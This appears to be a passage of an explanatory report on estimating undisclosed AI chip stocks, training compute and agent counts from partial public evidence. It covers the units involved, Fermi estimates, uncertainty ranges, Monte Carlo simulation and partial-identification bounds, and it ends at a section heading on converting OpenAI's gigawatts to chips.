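# Estimating Undisclosed AI Compute and Agent Deployment from Partial Public Evidence

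## What is left undisclosed, and the units used to measure it

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). The word can refer to a stock of specialised chips or to the number of arithmetic operations they perform. Companies need compute to build AI models and run them for customers, so the amount they have limits how large a model they can build and how much work it can do. Most of the figures are private, so researchers, regulators and investors estimate them from public evidence.

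Outsiders mostly ask about three quantities. The first is the stock of chips a company can use, which may differ a good deal from the stock it owns. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, described how OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own most of theirs but use a large share for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The second is the compute behind a particular model, which matters to regulators because some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount. The third is the number of AI agents running, where an agent is one session of a model that takes successive actions towards a task. That number helps outsiders estimate how much work AI is doing inside a company and whether the people there could plausibly supervise it.

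The companies almost certainly know their own compute figures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect developers of the most advanced models to track compute meticulously, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. They also consider the data highly sensitive, because a rival could use it to work out how large a company's resources are and how productively its researchers use them. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the long first phase of training. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the models it covers, but mostly to the authorities rather than the public.

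*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scorecard, graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. Nine of these concern compute, including the operations in the final training run, the total with experiments added, the hardware, the energy and how a company divides compute among its teams. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, including many rewritten indicators and the addition of companies that disclose little. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, is clearer evidence of declining disclosure because it disclosed a training figure of 6.00 × 10²³ operations in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

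### The audit of 62 systems

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record on 62 AI systems as of 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and 27 were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model and sells or gives access to it. The record had training-compute figures for 43 systems, including all 35 open-weight systems but only 8 of the closed ones. The 19 systems without a figure included every closed system in the sample released in 2026.

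Whether a figure is available depends on who built the model, how they release it and when, so the missing figures are not missing at random. An average or trend line based on the known values describes open-weight models and eight older closed ones. It is a poor guide to the newest closed models, which are usually the ones in question, and is probably too low for them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several of the most resource-intensive models without disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times, which outsiders could otherwise use to calculate the compute.

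Costa picked the 62 systems for a particular analysis, so the audit's percentages describe that sample and not the industry. Most of the 43 figures come from Epoch AI's database, which mixes numbers that developers published with Epoch AI's own estimates. Developers therefore likely disclosed their compute for well under 43 of the systems.

### What does reach the public

Partial evidence becomes public in several ways. Public companies file accounts and lists of contracts with regulators. Executives make remarks in interviews, on investor calls and sometimes under oath, as when Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told a court that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion. Some evidence comes from leaked documents, such as an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though that figure is a rival's guess. Local authorities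 publish permits for buildings, grid connections and generators. Satellite images show data centres under construction and the cooling equipment on their roofs, and trade statistics record chips and servers crossing borders. Anyone can also observe a product's response speed, price and usage limits.

Hardly any of these fragments is the number that people want. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is an example. From it, Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year and added up roughly $800 billion in named supply deals, but found no capacity in gigawatts and no split by type of chip. In an amended filing of 10 November, the company reported $900.9 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Only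 $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and much of the rest stretches out to 2045, so the total doesn't measure how much compute is running now. Converting dollars to chips, or megawatts to operations, depends on a handful of units.

### The units

*Training* means building a model. Software runs through a very large body of text and other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output is good. *Inference* means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Both draw on the same supply of chips. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so an estimate based only on the company's sales would miss most of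 its compute.

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Estimators state the size of a training run as a total in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and confusing the two makes a calculation wrong. A chip performs more FLOP per second when it stores each number in fewer bits (32, 16 or 8), so a quoted speed means little without the number format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the institute's guide to its database, counts operations the same way in every format.

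*Tokens* are the units in which a language model reads and writes text, each about three quarters of an English word. Token counts can be used to estimate compute, because producing one token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses.

A published number of agents, such as the 30,000 that Anthropic disclosed, is usable only with a definition of what it counts. *Concurrent agents* are those running at the same moment. A company might start a million agents in a day but never have more than a few thousand running at once.

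The *H100-equivalent*, or H100e, puts different chips on one scale. It expresses a quantity of chips as the number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, that would have the same peak 8-bit operations per second. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. Stanford HAI put the world's total at 17.1 million H100e. Totals also depend on whether they count chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI's figure for chips sold by the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e, of which about 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

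The H100e leaves out memory, which is a serious omission for inference. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's specifications give a single H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token, 140 billion operations at a peak of nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ per second, takes only about 0.07 milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes to reading memory. Operators reduce this waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each read of the parameters serves many tokens. Memory capacity then becomes the limit, because each user's conversation also has to be stored.

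Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and in the example above it would generate over 40% more tokens per second. An H100e total therefore indicates fairly well how much training a fleet of chips could do, but less accurately how many users or agents it could serve.

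*Power* figures come in two kinds. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power includes cooling and everything else on the site. Epoch AI's guide sets facility power at 1.08 times IT power for 2025, a ratio taken from Google's efficient data centres. Sites not built for AI tend to have higher ratios. Ignoring the power used by the rest of the server causes a larger error. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.82 times the chips' combined rating. Multiplying 700 watts by both ratios gives about 1,380 watts of facility power per H100, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 730,000 of them. Dividing a gigawatt by 700 watts gives 1.4 million, almost double.

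*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak performance that its user gets in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%. Utilisation is lower in research work, and Epoch AI lists waiting between experiments, failed jobs and debugging among the causes. Some of that loss is idleness, which is measured separately as *fleet utilisation*, the share of all a company's chips that are in use. If 80% of the chips are in use and each delivers 40% of its peak, the company gets 32% of its fleet's peak performance.

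### Estimating by factors

The usual way to combine such quantities is a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who often answered hard questions with a few rough numbers. At the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, Fermi stood about ten miles from the explosion and dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed. The blast carried them about two and a half metres, and from that distance he estimated that the bomb was as powerful as ten thousand tons of TNT. Later measurements were roughly twice as high. Fermi also reputedly asked students how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Most people don't know, but they can estimate the number from decent guesses at the city's population, the share of households with a piano, how often a piano needs tuning and how many pianos a tuner can tune in a year.

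A Fermi estimate replaces one unknown quantity with several that are easier to estimate, then multiplies or divides them. Errors in the guesses partly cancel if they push the result in different directions but compound if they all push it the same way, and the calculation doesn't show which has happened.

For a training run the factors are chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. Epoch AI's guide works through ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. The company wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, that is, the work of 2,500 V100 chips (an older Nvidia model) for one day, or of any other combination with the same product. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the V100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With utilisation at 0.3:

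2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the utilisation and the 16-bit format, which a large company would probably have used in 2020. At a utilisation of 0.5, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, about two thirds higher. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the numerical precision, and Epoch AI estimates that this omission could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

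An order-of-magnitude estimate should be right to within about a factor of ten. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold at which a decision would change. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The iGPT-L version of ImageGPT used less than 1/1,200 of that compute, so disagreement over utilisation could not change its classification. The AI21 Labs figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is about one-seventeenth of the threshold, so even an outside estimate ten times too high would have classified the model correctly.

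Ranking two similar companies requires more precise estimates. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic had a million or more. Estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten could not have shown which company had more. Epoch AI could rank them only because it had better evidence, including a power figure that OpenAI had published and the leaked memo about Anthropic. For a comparison this close, a best guess is of little use without a range and the probability that the true value falls within it.

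## Turning fragments into a range

To turn fragments into a range, an estimator first defines the quantity, its date and its scope, then writes the quantity as a product or sum of factors. The estimator next decides what each source can support and checks that the sources are independent, then puts a range on each factor and combines the ranges. Correct arithmetic in the last step can't fix a mistake in an earlier one.

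### Quantity, date and scope

An estimate of an AI company's compute depends on whether it includes the compute that cloud companies use to run its models for their own customers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models this way, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the compute involved at up to roughly 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI excluded this from OpenAI's total. It included the equivalent compute for Anthropic, roughly 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. Both choices are defensible, but the two totals don't cover quite the same thing.

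The date of a figure matters because fleets grow fast. OpenAI disclosed 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is about 10% growth a month. A figure dated only "the fourth quarter" could therefore be off by up to a third because of the imprecise date alone.

A total that covers only some models can serve as a rough floor for a larger group. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training 5,227 models hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download, emitted about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 24,000. The paper describes this as a conservative lower bound for publicly released open models, because it counts only models hosted on that site. The 60,000 figure is not a strict floor, because by the paper's own range those models may have produced only 36,000 tonnes.

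### Choosing the factors

Splitting a quantity into factors helps when there is better evidence about the parts than about the whole. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares Google's chips with the cloud business and other divisions. For 2025, Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's AI compute served the cloud business, so Epoch AI wrote:

DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half + (1 − cloud share) × DeepMind's part of the internal half

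This gave a 90% range of 32% to 67%. Epoch AI had no such statement for 2024, so it widened the range to between 25% and 75%, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess".

A good choice of factors also avoids counting the same unknown twice. Wang and colleagues calculated energy as power multiplied by time. More chips draw more power but finish the job sooner, so the number of chips cancels and the estimator doesn't need to know it. Estimating power and time separately, with a different range for the number of chips in each, would widen the energy range unnecessarily. Utilisation also cancels in their formula, but this is less justified because a chip delivering 40% of its peak operations usually draws far more than 40% of its rated power.

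### Floors, ceilings and central values

Some sources give only a lower or upper bound on a quantity. At the end of 2025, an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. If Anthropic used the whole site, it had at least that much compute. It also rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so averaging the 470,000 with estimates of its total compute would wrongly lower the result.

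Company accounts often reveal an upper limit on what a customer spent. The cloud company CoreWeave reported $2 billion of revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Its two largest customers accounted for 45% and 20% of that, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta also had a contract with CoreWeave, so it paid at most $200 million that quarter, an annual rate of $800 million. This limit covers only Meta's spending at CoreWeave and depends on Epoch AI having identified the two customers correctly.

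A spending line can also set a ceiling on one quantity without setting one on a closely related quantity. SpaceX reported $1.176 billion of AI research and development spending for 2024, which includes staff, data and work on the social network X. The laboratory xAI cannot have spent more than that on rented compute for research, but it could in principle have spent more on rented compute in total, because the cost of serving customers comes under a different heading.

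Central values come from direct disclosures and estimates of the quantity itself, and the range around each should depend on who produced the figure. Epoch AI allowed for an error of 10% downwards or 20% upwards in OpenAI's statement about its own power capacity, apart from rounding and questions of definition. For Anthropic, it had a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to make Anthropic look small, and it used a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

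### Sources with one origin

Ten articles that report the same number may all rely on one source. *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, examines the claim that a ChatGPT query needs about ten times as much electricity as a Google search. Goldman Sachs repeated the claim, which the article traces to a single Reuters news report. An estimator who counted each repetition as separate confirmation would narrow the range without having any evidence beyond that report.

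The duplication can be less obvious. OpenAI published its power figures as a chart with rounded labels, and Epoch AI measured the bars to try to get more precise values. The bar heights matched the labels, so OpenAI had probably drawn them from the rounded numbers, and measuring them added no precision.

Estimates can also share part of their error. The news site The Information reported Anthropic's cloud spending for both 2024 and 2025. If it misunderstood what the company counts as cloud spending, both numbers are probably wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI gave the errors in the two figures a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

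### A range for each factor

Reports on a single factor often disagree. For the price of an H100 in 2024, Epoch AI found analysts' figures of $25,000 to $40,000, an industry research firm's figure of $20,000 to $23,000, and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that implied an average of $25,000 for that generation of chips. Epoch AI settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000 and used the geometric mean, about $28,000, as the middle. The geometric mean is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, and it lies the same ratio from each end. In a range this narrow, the ordinary average is nearly identical. In a range from 1,000 to 100,000, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is 50,500, which is a poor guide to the middle because it is about 50 times the low end but half the high end.

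Estimators can easily state a 50% range and call it a 90% range. For Nvidia's GB200, a newer chip, the evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000, which Epoch AI considered reasonable as a range with a 50% chance of containing the truth. For its 90% range, it used $33,000 to $42,000, which it described as "a somewhat unprincipled widening". On a bell curve, a 90% range is about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range. Applying this standard conversion on a log scale gives roughly $32,000 to $44,000, so Epoch AI's guess was close but slightly too narrow.

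Estimators usually give such ranges a *lognormal distribution*, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Under this distribution, an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, and the quantity can't be negative. Epoch AI's results barely changed when it switched its price ranges for two chip families from other shapes to lognormal, but the shape matters more when ranges are wide.

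A lognormal distribution fits shares less well, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, gets between 33% and 80% of the company's AI compute. A lognormal with that range as its 90% interval would exceed 100% about once in 150 draws, so Epoch AI cut the distribution off at a share of 90%.

### Combining the ranges

Suppose an estimate of concurrent agents is the product of four factors whose middle values multiply to 100,000. Each factor has a 90% range of ×3 either way, from a third of its middle value to three times it. Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, gives a range for the product of ×81 either way, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If the ends of each factor's range were true limits, the product could never fall outside the ×81 range.

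But it would be a strange coincidence for four unrelated guesses all to be at their extremes in the same direction. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and independent errors that add together combine *in quadrature*: square them, add the squares and take the square root. If factor *i* has a 90% range of ×kᵢ either way and the factors are independent and lognormal, the range of the product is ×K, where

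ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln kₙ)²]

If four factors are each uncertain by ×3, the square root is 2 ln 3, so K is 3² = 9. The range is then about 11,000 to 900,000 agents.

One wide factor can dominate this sum. Three factors known to within ×1.2 and one known to within ×3 give a combined uncertainty of about ×3.1, only slightly wider than the ×3 factor alone. Better evidence about the three narrow factors would hardly narrow the range.

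When the errors are correlated, each pair of factors adds a term 2ρ ln kᵢ ln kⱼ under the square root, where ρ is the correlation between them. Four factors make six pairs, so if every k is 3 and every correlation is 0.5, the sum under the root is (4 + 6)(ln 3)², and K is 3 raised to the power √10, or about 32.

| Relation between the four errors | Range either way | Agents, around a middle of 100,000 |
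|---|---|---|
| Independent | ×9 | 11,000 to 900,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | ×32 | 3,100 to 3.2 million |
| Always in the same direction | ×81 | 1,200 to 8.1 million |

A correlation of 0.5 is moderate. It arises if half of the variance in each factor's error has a common cause, such as an analyst who is optimistic about everything or a newspaper that supplied all four numbers. Estimators often assume independence because it's convenient, but in this example that makes the range too narrow by a factor of more than three at each end. An estimator who can't tell whether the errors are correlated should report both ranges.

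Correlation can also narrow a range. If an estimate divides one factor by another and their errors tend to go in the same direction, the errors partly cancel and the extra term is subtracted.

Sums follow a similar rule, but with absolute amounts instead of ratios, so the largest items affect the range most. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Google owned 0.95 to 1.58 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.07 to 4.55 million H100e of its own TPU chips. Adding the two low ends and the two high ends gives 4.0 to 6.1 million. Epoch AI treated the two estimates as independent and got a narrower range of 4.25 to 5.85 million. It acknowledged that this was a simplification, because a mistake about Google's total purchases would push both estimates in the same direction, while Google might have bought fewer Nvidia chips if it had more TPUs.

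A small item in a sum can have a very rough range without adding much uncertainty to the total. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had 30,000 to 120,000 H100e of compute outside its main sites, a factor of two either way, within a total of about 635,000. It decided a more careful breakdown wasn't necessary.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The formulas work for products of lognormal factors, but real estimates also involve sums, cut-offs and irregularly shaped distributions, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI used 10,000 draws for its estimates of memory-chip supply and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of its 90% ranges.

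When an input appears twice in the formula, as the cloud share does in the DeepMind calculation, the program must draw it once per round and use that value in both places. To give two lognormal inputs a correlation of ρ, the program draws two independent numbers, z and w, from the standard bell curve. It uses z for the first input and ρz + √(1 − ρ²)w for the second.

Governments face the same problem when they add up a country's greenhouse gas emissions. The UN climate secretariat's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (UNFCCC, 2025) presents two ways to combine the uncertainties, simple error formulas and Monte Carlo simulation. According to a GHG Management Institute course page, the simple method allows only bell-curve errors and ignores the correlation that arises when several estimates use the same data. Simulation can handle other kinds of error, and it can account for correlation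 if the analyst specifies it. Running more draws makes the calculation more precise but does not correct bad inputs.

Simulation also suits ambiguous disclosures. OpenAI didn't say whether its 1.9 gigawatts meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thought IT power was much more likely and used a *mixture*, a distribution that combines two cases with a weight on each. In 90% of the draws, the simulation multiplied the disclosed figure by a number close to 1. In the other 10%, it divided the figure by a number that mostly fell between 1.1 and 1.7, to remove cooling and other overhead. The resulting correction factor has a median of 0.99 and a lopsided 90% range of 0.73 to 1.05.

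When a figure has two possible readings, averaging them is a mistake. Huang once said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI concluded that he had counted dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chip. Each Blackwell GPU has two, so under that reading the number of GPUs was three million. Someone who thought both readings equally likely should have drawn three million in half the rounds and six million in the rest, because the average, 4.5 million, is wrong under either reading.

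Some quantities may be zero. Meta signed several large contracts to rent compute in late 2025, but perhaps none of it was running by the end of the year. A lognormal distribution cannot produce zero, so Epoch AI gave a 25% chance to zero spending and used a lognormal range of $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year for the remaining 75%, capped at $5 billion. Converted into chips, this gave a median of 91,000 H100e and a 90% range from 0 to 279,000.

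The same method can produce a range whose lower end is also the best guess. Epoch AI was confident that SpaceXAI's Colossus sites had 554,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, and gave a one-in-three chance that part of a further batch of 110,000 chips was also on. The median and the lower end of the range are therefore both 554,000, while the upper end is 714,000. Writing the result as "554,000 plus or minus something" would misrepresent it.

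### Means, medians and the Fermi paradox

A wide lognormal distribution has a mean well above its median. Take a median of 100,000 agents with a 90% range of ×10 either way, from 10,000 to a million. A true value at the top of the range is 900,000 above the median, but one at the bottom is only 90,000 below it, so the high outcomes pull the average up. In general,

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln k ÷ 1.645 for a 90% range of ×k either way

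For ×10, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is about 2.7 times the median, or roughly 270,000 agents. The ratio of mean to median is only 1.25 for ×3 and about 8.5 for ×30.

The median is the better single guess, since the truth is as likely to be above it as below. In the ×10 example, the truth has only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the mean. The mean is the right figure for expected totals, such as the expected cost of supervising all the agents, but it depends heavily on extreme outcomes. About 40% of it comes from the highest 5% of outcomes, some of which may be impossible given the number of chips in the world. Even a ceiling that looks too high to matter can therefore lower the mean considerably while barely changing the median.

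Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed that multiplying single best guesses can give a badly misleading answer. The galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life should have arisen around many of them, yet nobody has found a sign of it. This expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and how long a civilisation remains detectable.

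Sandberg and colleagues' toy version has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for every factor gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

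The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, so the best guesses got the mean right, but they did not show how often several factors are low at once. The median is only about 9 civilisations, and there is a long tail below 1. Using a point estimate for each factor amounts, in the paper's words, to claiming "complete certainty" about all of them.

Sandberg and colleagues used ranges meant to reflect current science and found a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32. Much of this gap comes from their own judgement about how life begins, for which they used a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They also tried a method that relied less on that judgement, drawing each factor at random from values other researchers had published, and still found a 30% chance of fewer than one civilisation.

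The same mistake is possible in a compute estimate, although no factor in one is uncertain by anything like 50 orders of magnitude. Someone who multiplies four best guesses and gets 100,000 agents may conclude that there are fewer than a million. With an uncertainty of ×3 on each factor, the best guess is still 100,000, but the chance of more than a million is about 4% if the factors are independent and about 14% if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

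### Bounds from the evidence alone

All these probabilities depend on distributions that somebody chose. The economist Charles Manski has spent decades developing an alternative, *partial identification*, which uses only the data and a few well-supported assumptions. The result is usually a set of possible values with no probabilities assigned to them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains the method with a simple case of missing data. If some outcomes in a sample are missing and nothing indicates what they were, the share of the whole sample with some property lies between the share if none of the missing cases have it and the share if all of them do. The distance between these limits equals the fraction of the data that is missing.

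Costa's audit found training-compute figures for 43 of 62 AI systems. Suppose that 10 of the 43 were above some threshold. The share among all 62 would then be between 16%, if none of the 19 missing systems were above it, and 47%, if all of them were. A single estimate of 23% would require the missing systems to resemble the other 43, but they don't, because they include every closed model in the sample from 2026. Even the wider range is valid only if the 43 known figures are correct.

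An analyst can combine bounds from several sources by keeping only the values that all of them allow. In Manski's example, three doctors have records that put the survival rate of patients between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect the result. For compute, the analyst keeps the highest floor and the lowest ceiling, after checking that they refer to the same quantity on the same date. If the highest floor is above the lowest ceiling, at least one source or assumption is wrong.

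When the estimator knows two shares but not how they overlap, they can limit the overlap using bounds that go back to the logician George Boole and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If 80% of a company's chips are from Nvidia and 60% of its chips are running inference, then between 40% and 60% must be Nvidia chips running inference. Assuming independence would give exactly 48%, but the estimator has no evidence for that assumption. The same reasoning applies to the four factors of ×3. Each has a 10% chance of being outside its range, so the chance that at least one is outside could be as high as 40%. Without any assumption about how the factors are related or distributed, the estimator can guarantee only a 60% chance that the product is within ×81.

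Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Epoch AI's figures for Meta at the end of 2024 illustrate it. Meta had said it would use a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models, and Epoch AI's 90% range for all of Meta's running AI chips was 368,000 to 778,000 H100e. If the cluster was fully in use for that purpose, the research division had between 100,000 and 778,000 H100e. Even this range does not come purely from evidence, because its upper figure is the top of a probability range. Adding a guess that the division received 25% to 80% of the chips narrows the range to between 124,000 and 480,000. Epoch AI's median is 248,000. Almost anyone could accept the wider range, but the narrower one requires accepting the guess about how Meta divides its chips.

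### Are the distributions guesses in disguise?

The meaning of a "90% range" is open to question when nobody has measured the thing that varies. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, raise this objection to researchers who handle missing survey answers by putting a subjective probability distribution on what those answers might have been. They argue that there is commonly "little credible basis to choose a prior", and that the calculation then makes the conclusion look more precise than the evidence justifies. The same criticism applies to compute estimates. Epoch AI itself described its range for Meta's research division in 2025 as "pretty rough" and "vibe-sy".

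The objection is right that the percentages record a judgement, and running them through 10,000 simulated draws doesn't turn them into measurements. But dropping the distributions can leave a range too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped to propose worst-case calculations for missing survey data in 1954, had come to that view of their results by 1977. Giving only a range of 100,000 to 778,000 H100e also treats both ends as no less plausible than the middle, although it would be surprising if Meta had given its research division every chip it had. Giving a single best guess doesn't avoid choosing a distribution, because it puts all the probability on one value.

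Setting bounds also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which assumptions are credible enough to use. Manski accepts that the set of possibilities a decision-maker considers is subjective, though not arbitrary. He also accepts the use of probabilities when the decision-maker finds them credible, but objects to it in the many cases where they are not.

Publishing both ranges, with the assumptions that separate them, answers most of the objection. The distribution matters only if a decision would change somewhere between the floor and the ceiling, and in that case readers can see which guess the decision depends on. For Meta that is mostly the 25% to 80% guess, and a reader with better information about the company can replace it and rerun the calculation.

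## Estimating the compute available to one company

An estimate of one company's compute starts with the world's stock of AI chips, which sets an upper limit. The limit is loose, since the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025 was roughly ten times what OpenAI had, but it rules out some estimates. The sales figures used to calculate the stock also show which chips companies were installing in a given year, which an estimator needs to know to convert electrical power into compute.

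### The world's stock of chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, which totaled $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI splits this revenue among the types of chip, mostly using executives' remarks on investor calls, and then divides each chip's revenue by its average price.

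For Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), the method gives about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025, excluding versions made for China. At an average price of about $29,000, that is 4.3 million chips, compared with the 4 million reported by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. For Blackwell, the next generation, the method gives 2.54 million chips, compared with Huang's 3 million. These differences nearly cancel in the total chip count, which is 6.84 million against Huang's 7 million. But a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the method's estimate of total compute is about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set the Blackwell price too high, but it did not resolve the discrepancy.

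Google's TPUs need an extra step, because Google buys them from the chip company Broadcom at a price that neither publishes. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025 and indicated that roughly 65% of this came from custom processors, or about $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of that. To get a price, Epoch AI added up what each TPU costs to make and applied an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin:

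price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin, so the same revenue implies 25% more chips at the lower margin. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the price of the v7, the newest TPU in the data, was $12,000, while outside estimates ran from $8,000 to $13,000.

Amazon and Huawei don't report revenue from their AI chips in a usable form, so Epoch AI relied on Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and on analysts' counts for Huawei. All these sources together give the total of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, of which Nvidia supplied over 13 million.

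The total is only an approximate ceiling. It leaves out smaller chip designers, which probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. The figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, where most entries have a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

### Owned, operational and used chips

A company *owns* the chips it has bought. Its *operational* chips are those it has installed and switched on. The chips an AI developer *uses* are those available to it, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's figures count a rented chip as used even when it sits idle, so the number of chips used does not measure fleet utilisation.

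To assign Nvidia's chips to owners, Epoch AI began with Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates of each company's purchases in 2024 average 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI then checked these shares against Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of its capital spending even as Meta was expanding fast in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%.

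Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so ownership data is little direct help in estimating how much they have available.

Some of the chips a company owns are not yet operational because servers take time to build and install. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes delivery, before any cloud company has the chip. Overheating in racks of GB200s, a Blackwell model, also delayed many installations for months in early 2025. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, and acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking.

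Using one typical lag for every chip can give a misleading estimate when sales are growing fast. In Epoch AI's extreme hypothetical case, two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start work at once. If cumulative sales triple every year, a third of all chips sold are more than a year old. Applying a one-year lag to every chip would give an estimate that only this third is running. The true figure is 56%, because a third of the newer chips are running too.

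### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

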